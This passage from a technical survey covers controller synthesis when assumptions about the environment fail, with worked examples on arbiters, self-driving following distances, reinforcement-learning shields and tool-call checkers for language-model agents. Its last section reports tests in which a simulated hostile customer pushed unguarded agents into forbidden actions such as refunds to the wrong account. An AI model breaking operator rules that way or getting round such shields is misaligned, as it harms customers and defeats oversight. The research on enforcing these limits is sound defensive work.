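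Cooperative rational synthesis accepts the pair that uses every second step, because process 1 has no incentive to change. The other methods find no solution for process 2. All these methods differ in the same way if the designer knows nothing about a party and enters "true" as its goal. Cooperative synthesis then assumes that the party will follow any suggestion. The other methods treat the party as an unrestricted adversary, so they are safer when information is missing.

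### If several parties collude

In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by deviating alone, but two parties may gain by deviating together. Assume-guarantee synthesis for more than two parties has a similar gap if it only requires each party to succeed whenever all the others do. If one member of a coalition gives up its own goal, this condition no longer protects anyone outside the coalition.

Doomsday equilibria strengthen the condition by requiring each party to succeed whenever any other party does, so a coalition can't make an outsider fail without failing itself. Suppose each task in the scheduler example has its own driver, and driver 2 gives up its goal and requests task 2 in every round. The scheduler can meet the stronger condition by never starting a task again, but this also punishes driver 1, even if it hasn't deviated, and makes the scheduler miss its own deadlines. The threat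 may deter drivers that pursue their goals, but the scheduler has no guarantee against a driver that doesn't.

Assume-admissible synthesis handles coordination better. Brenguier and colleagues prove that if any group of parties switches to other admissible strategies, everyone outside the group still succeeds, even if the group planned the switch. But the theorem doesn't cover driver 2 in the example, because giving up an achievable goal is a dominated strategy. A driver might still do this if a third party pays for it or if several components have the same owner.

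The designer can model such a group as one party with a joint goal. Another option, included in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024), is to assume Pareto-optimal responses, where no member could do better without another doing worse. One member may then give up its goal if another gains as a result. If the designer can't say what the group wants, they set its goal to "true", and the system needs a strategy that wins against anything the group can do.

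## Keeping guarantees when an assumption breaks in operation

Once the controller is in service, the real environment may break whichever assumption the designer chose. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with an arbiter like the one in the section on best-effort strategies. The arbiter must grant each request in the step it arrives but never grant both clients at once.

The specification is realizable under the assumption that the two requests never arrive in the same step, G(¬r0 ∨ ¬r1). If they do, neither the plain implication nor strict semantics constrains the arbiter any further, so it may refuse every later request. A tool that minimizes circuit size can produce such an arbiter, since a circuit that grants no requests after the violation may be smaller.

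*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012), which describes a GR(1) tool, reports that in practice synthesized systems sometimes stop all useful interaction after a safety assumption is violated. Ehlers notes that engineers who build safety-critical systems by hand usually make sure that some guarantees still hold. A hand-built arbiter would probably ignore one of the two requests and carry on.

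### Removing or weakening assumptions

The simplest remedy is to delete any assumption that the specification doesn't need. Bloem and colleagues expect this to help rarely, because designers tend to add assumptions only when synthesis fails without them. The arbiter needs its assumption, since no output satisfies the guarantees when both requests arrive. But if grants could come one step late, an arbiter that alternated between the clients would need no assumption.

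An assumption that can't be deleted may still be stronger than necessary. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Topcu and others that weakens the safety assumptions as finely as GR(1) allows without extra output signals. The new controller keeps all its guarantees when the environment violates the old assumptions but satisfies the new ones.

In *Correct High-level Robot Behavior in Environments with Unexpected Events*, Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit (2014) instead add recovery transitions to the controller, which are moves for situations that the assumptions exclude. These let the robot continue towards its goals wherever possible. However, the controller doesn't account for possible violations when choosing its normal moves, so when a violation occurs, it may be in a position with no recovery transition.

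### Surviving up to k violations at a time

A controller can prepare for violations by staying in states from which it can recover. In *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults*, Huang, Schewe and colleagues (2012) call a system k-resilient if it can survive infinitely many groups of up to k faults, given enough fault-free time to recover after each group.

Their algorithm starts by marking every non-error state as "good". It keeps a good state only if the system can stay among the good states until the first fault and then return to them, even if the environment injects up to k faults in total before the return. It repeats this with the smaller set until the set stops shrinking.

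A small example, adapted from one of theirs, has four states in a row. Each fault moves the system one state right, each fault-free step lets it move one state back left, and state 4 is a permanent error. The computation for k = 2 goes as follows.

| Round | Good states | State removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, because one fault leads to the error |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, because one fault leads out of the good states and a second leads to the error |
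| 3 | 1 | none, because two faults lead to state 3 and two fault-free steps lead back |

State 1 is therefore 2-resilient. It isn't 3-resilient, because three faults in a row reach the error. The length of the recovery period also matters, because with only one fault-free step between groups of faults, a sequence of two faults, one repair and two more faults would also end in state 4.

A limit on the number of faults between recoveries is much easier to meet than a limit on the total number of faults. Huang and colleagues consider a 20-hour flight with one fault every 10 hours on average and repairs that take 36 seconds. The probability of more than one fault during the flight is 59.4%, but the probability of a second fault during a repair is about 0.2%. For a limit of three faults instead of one, the probabilities are 14.3% and 2 · 10⁻⁷%. Like the earlier figures for packet losses, these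 are too optimistic if faults share a cause, such as a power surge.

In 2014, Ehlers and Topcu adapted k-resilience to GR(1), replacing faults with violations of safety assumptions. According to Bloem and colleagues, when a controller can tolerate violations of either of two assumptions but not both, the method presents every option in which tolerating more violations of one assumption would mean tolerating fewer of another. In *DCSYNTH* (2017), Wakankar, Pandya and Matteplackel restate the resilience condition using two numbers, k and b. A recovery period is at least b consecutive steps without a violation, and at most k violations may occur between two recovery periods. The four-state system meets this condition with k = 2 and b = 2.

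Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, look for strategies that withstand as many unmodelled disturbances as possible.

None of this helps the arbiter handle simultaneous requests. A resilient system has to keep all its guarantees during the violations, and the arbiter can't do that for even one violation. Its designer has to decide which guarantee may fail, and for how long.

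### Limiting how far the guarantees may fail

One option is to require the guarantees to hold at every step where the assumption holds, whatever happened earlier. The arbiter then has to resume serving single requests immediately after a double request. Wakankar and colleagues' tool supports this rule. For steps where the assumption fails, it accepts soft requirements, which the controller satisfies as far as it can in order of priority. If the designer ranks mutual exclusion first, client 0 second and client 1 third, the arbiter grants only client 0 when both clients request.

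Soft requirements can leave low-priority clients waiting indefinitely, because the tool picks the best output for the current step without considering later steps. Wakankar and colleagues synthesized an arbiter for six clients with a soft requirement to answer each of them within two steps. The highest-priority client waited at most two steps and the next at most three, but the other four had no limit on their wait.

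RATSY instead compares the number of violations by the environment and the system over the whole run. A system is robust if finitely many violations of safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of safety guarantees. Since any violation could be the last, the system has to recover after each one. A stricter version bounds the ratio of guarantee violations to assumption violations. Suppose the environment violates an assumption by sending two requests at once. An arbiter that drops one of them violates a guarantee once each time this happens, so its ratio is 1. An arbiter that refuses all later requests has no finite bound. Bloem and colleagues object that such methods optimize only the worst case, so the system may still do less than it could when the environment is more cooperative.

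### Degrees of truth

Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider introduced robust LTL, which builds this proportionality into the logic by giving each formula one of five truth values. Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann (2022) explain these values for the formula "always p" in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*.

| Value | When "always p" has this value |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step |
| 0111 | p fails at some step, but holds at every step from some point on |
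| 0011 | p holds infinitely often, but also fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

An implication has the value 1111 if its right side is at least as true as its left side. Otherwise it has the value of its right side.

In the arbiter example, a single double request lowers the assumption's value to 0111. If the arbiter drops one request and then works normally, its guarantees also have the value 0111, so the implication is fully true (1111). If the arbiter instead refuses every later request, and requests keep arriving with pauses between them, the guarantees hold during the pauses and fail at the requests. The guarantees and the implication then both have the value 0011, so a solver that demands 1111 rejects this arbiter.

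However, the scale doesn't distinguish one violation from a million, since both give 0111, and no value limits how long the system may take to recover. If double requests keep occurring forever, the guarantees need to hold only infinitely often, and the arbiter may ignore most of its clients' requests.

A strategy that secures the highest value the system can guarantee may still ignore chances to do better. Nayak and colleagues therefore define adaptive strategies. Automata run alongside the system and detect when a move by the environment lets the system guarantee a higher value, and the system then switches to a strategy that does so. A strongly adaptive strategy also gives the environment as many opportunities as possible to make such moves. Strongly adaptive strategies don't always exist, but an algorithm can decide whether one does. Computing either type is 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary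 LTL synthesis.

With multi-tier goals, designers can choose the grades themselves. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) use a list of objectives, each of which includes all the easier ones. For example, the first might be to clean room A, and the second to also deliver a package to room B. At every point, the strategy guarantees the hardest objective it can and keeps as many of the harder ones as possible within reach. While the door to room B is closed, the robot guarantees only the cleaning. If someone opens the door and the robot can then guarantee the delivery, it must complete it.

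This method extends best-effort synthesis, and the strategy it looks for always exists. The computation time is quadratic in the number of objectives but doubly exponential in their size. The designer has to rank the objectives in a single order, so the method can't express two equally acceptable fallback goals.

### Noticing a violation and warning a person

The runtime monitors from the section on mining assumptions can raise an alarm and also trigger changes to the controller or the assumptions. *INPROVF* (2025) repairs a robot's controller with the help of a language model when a single step violates a safety assumption. Wong and colleagues start with a set of candidate assumptions and update it whenever the robot observes a violation.

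Some controllers can hand control to a human operator instead. Bloem and colleagues describe a method by Li and others for unrealizable specifications. It computes a counterstrategy that allows the environment several possible moves at each step, and the controller checks whether the environment's actual moves still fit it. If they don't, the controller can continue. If they do, it alerts the operator at least a minimum number of steps before the specification could fail.

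That number depends on how long the operator needs to take over. An operator who needs five seconds, with a controller that makes ten moves per second, needs at least 50 steps' warning. Warning earlier also produces more unnecessary alarms, because the environment has more time to depart from the counterstrategy. The proof covers only the steps before the handover, and the operator takes over in a position where no strategy is certain to succeed against an adversary with the same powers.

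### Learning a weaker specification from a violation

After a violation, the designer can also revise the specification and synthesize a new controller. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel automate this revision in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, a September 2026 preprint. Their method takes a realizable specification and a recorded trace that violates its assumptions. It searches for weaker assumptions that allow the trace, and weakens the guarantees only if necessary.

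The earlier arbiter, whose input a is on when the bus is accessible, illustrates the problem. Its specification assumes G a, but in operation a is off at the first step. An earlier method by Buckworth and others deletes both the assumption and the rule against granting while the bus is locked. The resulting specification is realizable, but the new controller can ignore the lock. Weakening the assumption to GF a would have kept every guarantee.

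Georgescu and colleagues mention a second repair that keeps every guarantee, the assumption G((g1 ∨ g2) → a). This formula is logically equivalent to the arbiter's guarantee not to grant while the bus is locked. In GR(1) the value of a is set before the arbiter chooses its grants, so the environment can leave the bus locked forever. The arbiter can then serve a client only by breaking the guarantee and the assumption in the same step. A repair can thus keep the text of every guarantee and still remove the protection that one of them gave.

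When two repairs have the same guarantees, Georgescu and colleagues prefer the one with the stronger assumptions, which reverses the usual preference, because a single trace is weak evidence for a large change. Suppose the method picks one of two possible weakenings, and a later trace fits only the other. Weakening the assumptions again to allow both traces may make the specification unrealizable unless some guarantee is also weakened. However, stronger assumptions are likely to be violated again sooner, so this preference suits systems that someone can update frequently.

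Logic alone sometimes can't determine which guarantee to keep. For example, a mine pump must switch on after high water and off after a methane alarm, and its designer assumed that the two never occur together. Once that assumption is broken, the controller can keep either guarantee but not both. The method returns both options, and a person who knows that pumping during a methane leak could cause an explosion will choose the guarantee that switches the pump off.

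In five case studies, the method did consistently better than a baseline that deletes violated assumptions and unachievable guarantees. It also found repairs that preserved all the original guarantees. Some other assumption could therefore replace the broken one in each study, but the replacement may not have been true of the environment, because it only had to fit the recorded behaviour.

### Failures that the controller cannot detect

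Monitoring and repair both depend on detecting the violation. If the broken assumption is that a sensor works, the controller may be unable to detect it. *LTLf Synthesis Under Unreliable Input* (Hagemeier, De Giacomo and Vardi, 2024) handles this case with two specifications. The main one must hold if the inputs are correct, and the backup must hold whatever the true values of the unreliable inputs were.

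In one example, a hiker wants to eat every harmless berry along a trail but can't always recognize the poisonous ones. Her backup goal is not to be sick at the end. Eating only the berries that look harmless could leave her sick. If medicinal herbs grow somewhere along the trail, she can meet both goals without finding out whether her senses misled her, by eating every berry, collecting the herbs and taking them after the last berry.

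The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. Hagemeier and colleagues tested three algorithms and found that their performance ranking was the reverse of the ranking by theoretical bound.

Violated liveness assumptions are the main failures that a system cannot detect, because no finite trace can refute a liveness assumption. Methods that tolerate broken safety assumptions generally assume that the liveness assumptions hold. *Robustness in the presence of liveness* uses the example of five philosophers around a table, where neighbours can't eat at the same time. A scheduler must let each philosopher eat until she is no longer hungry, and must eventually feed everyone who is hungry. The assumption is that every philosopher who is eating eventually stops being hungry.

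If one philosopher eats forever, her two neighbours can never eat. The scheduler could still let the remaining two take turns, but the implication doesn't require this. Since the scheduler can't wait for proof that the assumption has failed, its strategy must handle this case from the start. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) requires a GR(1) controller to fulfil as many guarantees as possible when liveness assumptions fail, which here means continuing to serve the two unblocked philosophers.

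## Setting the adversary's limits for vehicles and robots

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no winning strategy against an unrestricted adversary, because if the drivers around it all decide to hit it, it has nowhere to go. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a car could avoid such positions only by staying in the parking lot. Robots face the same difficulty in simpler surroundings. For example, the supervisors in Conner and colleagues' work needed an assumption that actions sometimes succeed.

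Designers of self-driving cars have to state what they assume other road users will not do. Test driving is a poor substitute for these assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human driving results in about one death per million hours. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, and start again whenever it changed the planning software.

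### The following-distance rule

The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalizes the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Under its five rules, drivers must not hit someone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on their right of way. They must also be careful where they can't see far, and avoid any accident they can avoid without causing another.

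The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a formula for the gap between two cars. Suppose the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed w. RSS assumes that the front car never brakes harder than c and never reverses. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which it may still accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. Before it stops, it travels at most

vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b),

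where the last term is the braking distance from its new speed, v + aρ. The front car travels at least w²/(2c) before it stops. The gap has to cover the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or zero if this is negative.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough if b is smaller than c. Once the cars have the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or the end.

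If both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², then d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.125 − 56.25, or about 79 m. If the front car may stop instantly, the last term disappears and d is about 135 m. The table also shows how many cars per hour one lane can carry if every car is 5 m long and keeps exactly this distance.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Distance | Cars per hour |
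|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 60 m | 1,650 |
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 1,130 |
| No limit | 135 m | 770 |

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car must then respond as described, braking after ρ seconds until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not start again while the situation is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car following these rules never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also uses a theorem prover to show that the model is collision-free in the direction of travel.

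In synthesis terms, the front car's braking limit is an assumption and avoiding a collision is the guarantee. The guarantee isn't vacuous, because the rear car cannot force the front car to brake harder than c. The rear car must also keep braking if the assumption fails. If it does, and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that started 79 m behind hits it at no more than about 9.5 m/s.

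The formula itself can give too short a distance when the rear car has the better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, noticed that the cars can collide midway through braking even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. For example, with b = 8, c = 4 and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a distance of zero, but the rear car needs almost 2 m. Koopman and colleagues added a second condition to cover such cases.

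### Several cars, and oncoming ones

When a car has several neighbours, RSS has it calculate the highest acceleration each one allows separately, then stay within the lowest of these limits. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up when someone approaches from behind. If they did, a car could be required to accelerate for the driver behind and brake for the driver in front at the same time, and the specification would be unrealizable.

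For two cars driving towards each other in one lane, RSS makes the stronger assumption that the other driver will brake too. It sets the safe distance to the sum of their stopping distances. This is about 131 m if both cars travel at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², with the same response time and acceleration. If the other driver never brakes, no distance is enough for a car that can only stop in its lane.

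### IEEE 2846

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values in these formulas. IEEE (2022) took a smaller step with IEEE 2846, a standard for automated driving. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must consider about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. The front car's hardest braking is an assumption of this kind.

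The standard covers road vehicles and isn't tied to RSS. It also suggests ways to check whether a safety model takes the assumptions into account. The IEEE working group excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope, and warns that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios. A developer can therefore consider every listed assumption and still choose a bad value for one of them. A separate recommended practice, IEEE 3321 (IEEE, 2024), describes how to choose values, update them as a situation develops, and validate them.

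IEEE 2846 is an active standard. According to a status report by IEEE (2026), an amendment that adds scenarios and road users was on sale as an approved draft in May 2026, with formal publication planned for the summer. The working group had eight voting members at the time, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attended as observers.

### Worst-case reachability

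RSS gives a separate formula for each kind of encounter, while reachability analysis computes the dangerous positions from the cars' equations of motion. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) treats an encounter as a pursuit game in which the other car tries to cause a collision and the robot car tries to avoid one.

Let z describe the cars' relative position and heading and their two speeds, and let l(z) be the distance to a collision, which is negative if the cars overlap. The solver computes V(z), the smallest value that l reaches within a time horizon if the robot car tries to keep that value high and the other car tries to make it low. The states with V(z) ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube. The other car can force a collision from these states, so they correspond to the states that an algorithm deletes when it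 solves a safety game. A safety controller takes over when z reaches the edge of the tube.

The guarantee covers everything the other car can physically do, which is a problem in traffic. Two cars passing each other in neighbouring lanes are often inside the tube, since either driver could swerve at the last moment. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that, for absolute safety, the planned path could not cross any possible manoeuvre of another vehicle. In a crowded street, there may be no such path.

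### Narrowing the adversary by rules and by prediction

Assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules can shrink the tube. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies this to a road with a no-passing sign. The method computes everywhere the other car could go, then removes the forbidden area and any positions the car could reach only by driving through it. This gives the automated car a better chance of finding a safe path. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, uses predictions of this type. It guarantees no collisions only if other drivers obey the assumed rules and fit the assumed model of their behaviour.

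Li and colleagues narrow the adversary's possible actions by predicting its next manoeuvre. From driving data, they derived six modes: slowing down, driving steadily, speeding up, turning left, turning right and circling a roundabout. Each mode has its own range of accelerations and turning rates, and its own smaller tube. If the other car's behaviour fits none of the modes, the controller assumes only that car's physical limits. A tube takes hours to compute, so the robot car looks up precomputed tubes in a table.

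Li and colleagues simulated an intersection and a roundabout and counted how often the cars came within half a metre of each other. This happened 32 times without a safety controller, once with the worst-case controller and twice with the prediction-based one. The worst-case controller pushed the robot car further off its planned path than the prediction-based one did in five of the six test cases. In the sixth, the prediction-based controller steered towards a kerb, a second controller took over to avoid it, and the car lost its route.

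These tests measure the drawbacks of the worst-case assumption but not the risk of dropping it, because the other car always drove exactly as predicted. In real traffic, the probability that the guarantee holds is the probability that the prediction is right multiplied by the probability that the mode is right. If both are 0.9, the result is 0.81, which is far too low for a safety claim on its own. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a game-theoretic model of human behaviour to adjust the car's caution as it drives. It reports less conservatism on real driving data with no loss of safety, provided that its assumptions about drivers are reasonable.

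### Speed and collisions in a cut-in

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which predictions could fail. In a simulation based on recorded highway traffic, a car starts to change lanes, pauses, and then abruptly continues as the automated car approaches. The team ran the simulation three times for each of eleven initial gaps.

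| What the planner avoids | Runs with a collision | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars' positions if they keep their current velocity | 18% | 20.2 m/s |
| One predicted path per car | 27% | 19.9 m/s |
| Learned range of behaviour, in a backup plan only | 0% | 19.3 m/s |
| Worst-case range, in a backup plan only | 0% | 15.8 m/s |
| Learned range of behaviour, in its only plan | 0% | 14.3 m/s |

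The team's own planner, in the third row, first assumes that other cars speed up or slow down by at most 0.2 m/s². Whenever it observes a stronger manoeuvre, it widens the range for that car, much like a runtime monitor that revises an assumption. It makes two plans that share their first 0.4 seconds. The main plan is based on what is likely to happen, while the backup plan avoids every position that the other cars could reach within the learned range.

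Narrowing the adversary's limits raised the mean speed by about 23%, from 15.8 to 19.3 m/s, without a collision. The last row suggests that the backup plan matters at least as much, since the planner without one was the slowest despite using the learned range. That planner also used different optimization software, though, which may have affected its speed. In a second test, at a junction without traffic lights, the worst-case planner waited until the junction was completely clear, while the two planners without ranges crashed.

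The zeros in the table are limited evidence of safety. Even if the 33 runs were independent, the true collision rate could be about 9%, and all the runs used variants of one scene. The "worst case" also limited accelerations to 3 m/s², although cars can brake much harder than that. The safety theorem for the learned range applies only if the range stays unchanged for longer than the four-second planning horizon. It therefore doesn't cover the moments when passengers most need it, just after another driver has done something new.

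### Convenient limits and rare events

Designers have a reason to choose limits that keep traffic moving, whether or not other cars stay within them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the front car may be able to brake harder than c, and that a very large c would make driving extremely defensive. In the table of following distances, raising c from 8 to 10 m/s² reduces a lane's capacity by about 12%, which is a commercial argument for the lower figure.

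Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked for Intel, examined RSS with Intel's funding. Intel was testing the model in its own vehicles with Mobileye. The researchers note that most cars aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²), but that some cars on public roads probably can. They argue that calling a limit a worst case when it only usually holds "simply buries the problem".

However, a single limit that covered every case would be too cautious to be useful. For two cars at 25 m/s, Koopman and colleagues calculate safe distances from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each can brake. The longest is for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip, and it is far too long for a dry summer road. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car may still pick the wrong region. Weather data and maps can help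 it choose, for example by making it more cautious before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

Some events exceed any reasonable limit. A falling boulder can stop the car in front faster than its brakes could, spilled cargo can make the road slippery, and the car in front can swerve to reveal a much slower one. One driver will rarely meet such events, but they add up across a fleet. If a fleet's cars face a million emergency stops a year and one in 10,000 exceeds the assumed limit, the guarantee lapses 100 times a year.

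### Fault without prevention

The main theorem about responsibility in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) states that whoever follows the policy won't be held responsible for an accident. It doesn't guarantee that no accident will happen, since a driver can follow every rule and still be in a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the RSS model, notes that the model's result on responsibility isn't a rigorous theorem, because RSS doesn't formally define its principles of responsibility.

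Fault can also determine which dangers a planner considers. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes predictions that leave out any behaviour for which the other road user would be solely responsible, which could include running a red light. A planner that ignores this possibility does not need to leave room to stop at a green light, although an attentive human driver might see the other car coming and slow down.

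RSS partly answers this objection by requiring a car to avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another. There is also a proof that no accidents would happen if all road users kept to the RSS assumptions and responded properly, but on roads shared with human drivers that condition fails every day. RSS can also misplace blame in the other direction. According to *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), it can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from the prescribed response. A regulator assessing a car's safety should therefore ask how often it is in a collision, as well as how often it causes one.

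## Setting the adversary's limits for learned and language-model agents

Driving models set explicit limits on what other road users can do, and the designer knows how their own car responds. With a learned controller, the designer doesn't know how their own system will respond. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. It may do well on average and still choose a disastrous action in a situation that was rare in training. A shield guards against this by blocking or correcting unsafe actions while the agent runs.

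### How a shield chooses the allowed actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from two automata. One expresses the safety rule, and the other is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model of which observations can follow which actions. Together they form a safety game in which the environment chooses the next observation and the system chooses the next action. The solver computes the winning states as described in the first section. The shield then allows every action that keeps the play in those states, whatever the environment does next, and blocks the rest.

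Their example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to one litre flows out per second, and an open valve lets in one to two litres per second. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. The abstraction needs only these ranges, not probabilities. It also leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent learns to reduce by itself.

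The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. In both cases, the proof holds whatever the agent proposes, so the shield treats the agent as an unrestricted adversary too.

The proof depends on the abstraction being correct. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses five litres per second, the run counts as a win for the system because the abstraction was wrong, and the shield may allow any action from then on. A designer who wants protection after such an event needs one of the methods for tolerating violated assumptions.

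### A drone on a small grid

Suppose a drone must stay on a five-by-five grid. At each step it remains in its cell or moves one cell north, south, east or west, and the wind may then push it in one of these four directions. The table shows how the shield changes with the strength of the wind. Without a shield, the drone has five possible actions in each of the 25 cells, or 125 in total.

| Longest push | Cells from which the drone can stay on the grid | Allowed actions, all cells together |
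|---|---|---|
| No wind | 25 | 105 |
| One cell | 21 | 45 |
| Two cells | 0 | 0 |

If the wind can push the drone one cell, the drone has to end its own move in the inner block of nine cells. It can't get there from a corner in one move, so the solver deletes the four corners. If the wind can push it two cells, the drone has to end its move in the centre. It can get there only from the centre and the four cells next to it, so the solver deletes all the other cells. But the wind can push the drone from the centre to the edge, which has been deleted, so the solver deletes the remaining five cells in the next round, and no shield exists.

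Limiting the wind's timing can make a shield possible again. Suppose the wind can still push the drone two cells, but a calm step follows every push. The drone can then stay on the grid starting from five cells if the wind may push next, and from 13 cells if a calm step comes next. But if the real wind pushes north twice in a row, it can carry the drone off the grid even though the shield worked as designed.

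### Shields that run out of safe actions

Real robots have continuous positions and speeds, which makes the game infinite. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses an extension of LTL with real numbers. It restricts this logic to a fragment in which a solver can always decide whether the shield has a safe action for every observation and every memory state.

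They tested this on a robot that uses distance sensors to find a target among unknown obstacles. One rule forbids collisions. Another keeps the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat an action in the same place within a set number of steps. Together, the rules can leave the robot with no permitted action. When the second rule covered 100 steps and the robot had only three categories of action, this happened in 336 of 500 test episodes. With 30 categories it never happened in the tests, but the solver found that it still could. By the 3/n rule from the section on mining assumptions, 500 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%.

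A realizable shield reduced the collision rates of four trained agents from between 1% and 4% to zero in 500 runs each. A fifth agent, which received no sensor data, collided in 78% of runs without a shield and in about 1% with the full shield. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the robot's incomplete view of its surroundings, which more sensors would improve. The real environment could therefore do something the specification had left out.

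If no shield exists, the designer needs to know which power of the environment to limit. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for a short environment strategy that forces a violation. The simplest kind is a fixed sequence of inputs, like the countertraces described earlier. On the grid with two-cell pushes, three pushes north drive any drone that starts in the centre off the grid. A wind that reacts to the drone's moves can do this in two pushes. If the drone leaves the centre, the first push, in the same direction, takes it off the grid. If it stays, the first push takes it to the edge and the second takes it off.

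Fixed sequences are easier to find and read, but some unrealizable specifications have none. In tests on industrial specifications, the faster version of the method searched for fixed sequences of up to 100 steps in less than 30 seconds. Searching for reacting strategies of up to ten steps took between 6 and 90 minutes.

Rodríguez and colleagues also use a drone in the wind as an example. The fixed sequence shows that the specification allows turbulence too strong for any drone to resist. The reacting strategy shows that it allows the wind to change direction at every step, which they consider unrealistic. The designer can use these explanations to see which limits would help, but still needs weather data to judge whether real wind stays within them.

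### Checking the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Many rules for such agents concern the order of calls, such as a rule that a customer-service agent must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. A component that checks each call against the history can enforce these rules as a shield does.

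*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call a language model proposes before issuing it. A solver determines whether the session could still satisfy all the rules after that call. If not, Agent-C has the model generate another. The paper proves that every call Agent-C issues passes this check and that every session that ends normally satisfies the rules, assuming that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime.

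Agent-C's tests treat the user as hostile. In 17 retail and 17 airline tasks, a language model played a customer who wanted something forbidden, such as a refund to the wrong account. The table gives the retail results, averaged over three trials. DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge, and AgentSpec enforces handwritten rules.

| Agent | Kept the rules | Did the intended harm |
|---|---|---|
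| Claude Sonnet 4.5, unguarded | 24% | 29% |
| GPT-5, unguarded | 71% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B, unguarded | 71% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B with DynaGuard | 67% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 98% | 2% |
| Each of the three models with Agent-C | 100% | 0% |

The difference between 14% and 20% is a single task, so it doesn't show that DynaGuard made the agent worse. The proof predicts the 100% result, and the absence of harm follows because the team counted harm only where the agent also broke the rules. The tests therefore don't measure how much harm an agent could do while keeping the rules. On ordinary retail tasks, Agent-C raised the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed within the rules from 77% to 80%.

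Agent-C's check is closer to satisfiability than to realizability. Suppose an agent that opens a complaint must later pay a refund, and may pay refunds only to customers it has identified. Agent-C would let the agent open the complaint before identifying the customer, because the identification might succeed later. If the identification fails, the agent can't pay the refund without breaking a rule, and the session ends in an error state that the theorem doesn't cover. A controller synthesized against an adversarial environment would identify the customer before opening the complaint.

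*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does use a game, in which the environment chooses the outcome of each tool call. Its solver identifies calls that would make a violation unavoidable, which MENTOR blocks, and calls that bring the agent closer to finishing its task, which it recommends. But MENTOR still counts a call as safe if some complete run that follows the rules remains possible. In the terms used for best-effort strategies, both systems stop a history from becoming losing but don't ensure that it is winning. If every booking fails, for example, MENTOR keeps a travel-booking agent running until it reaches a preset number of calls.

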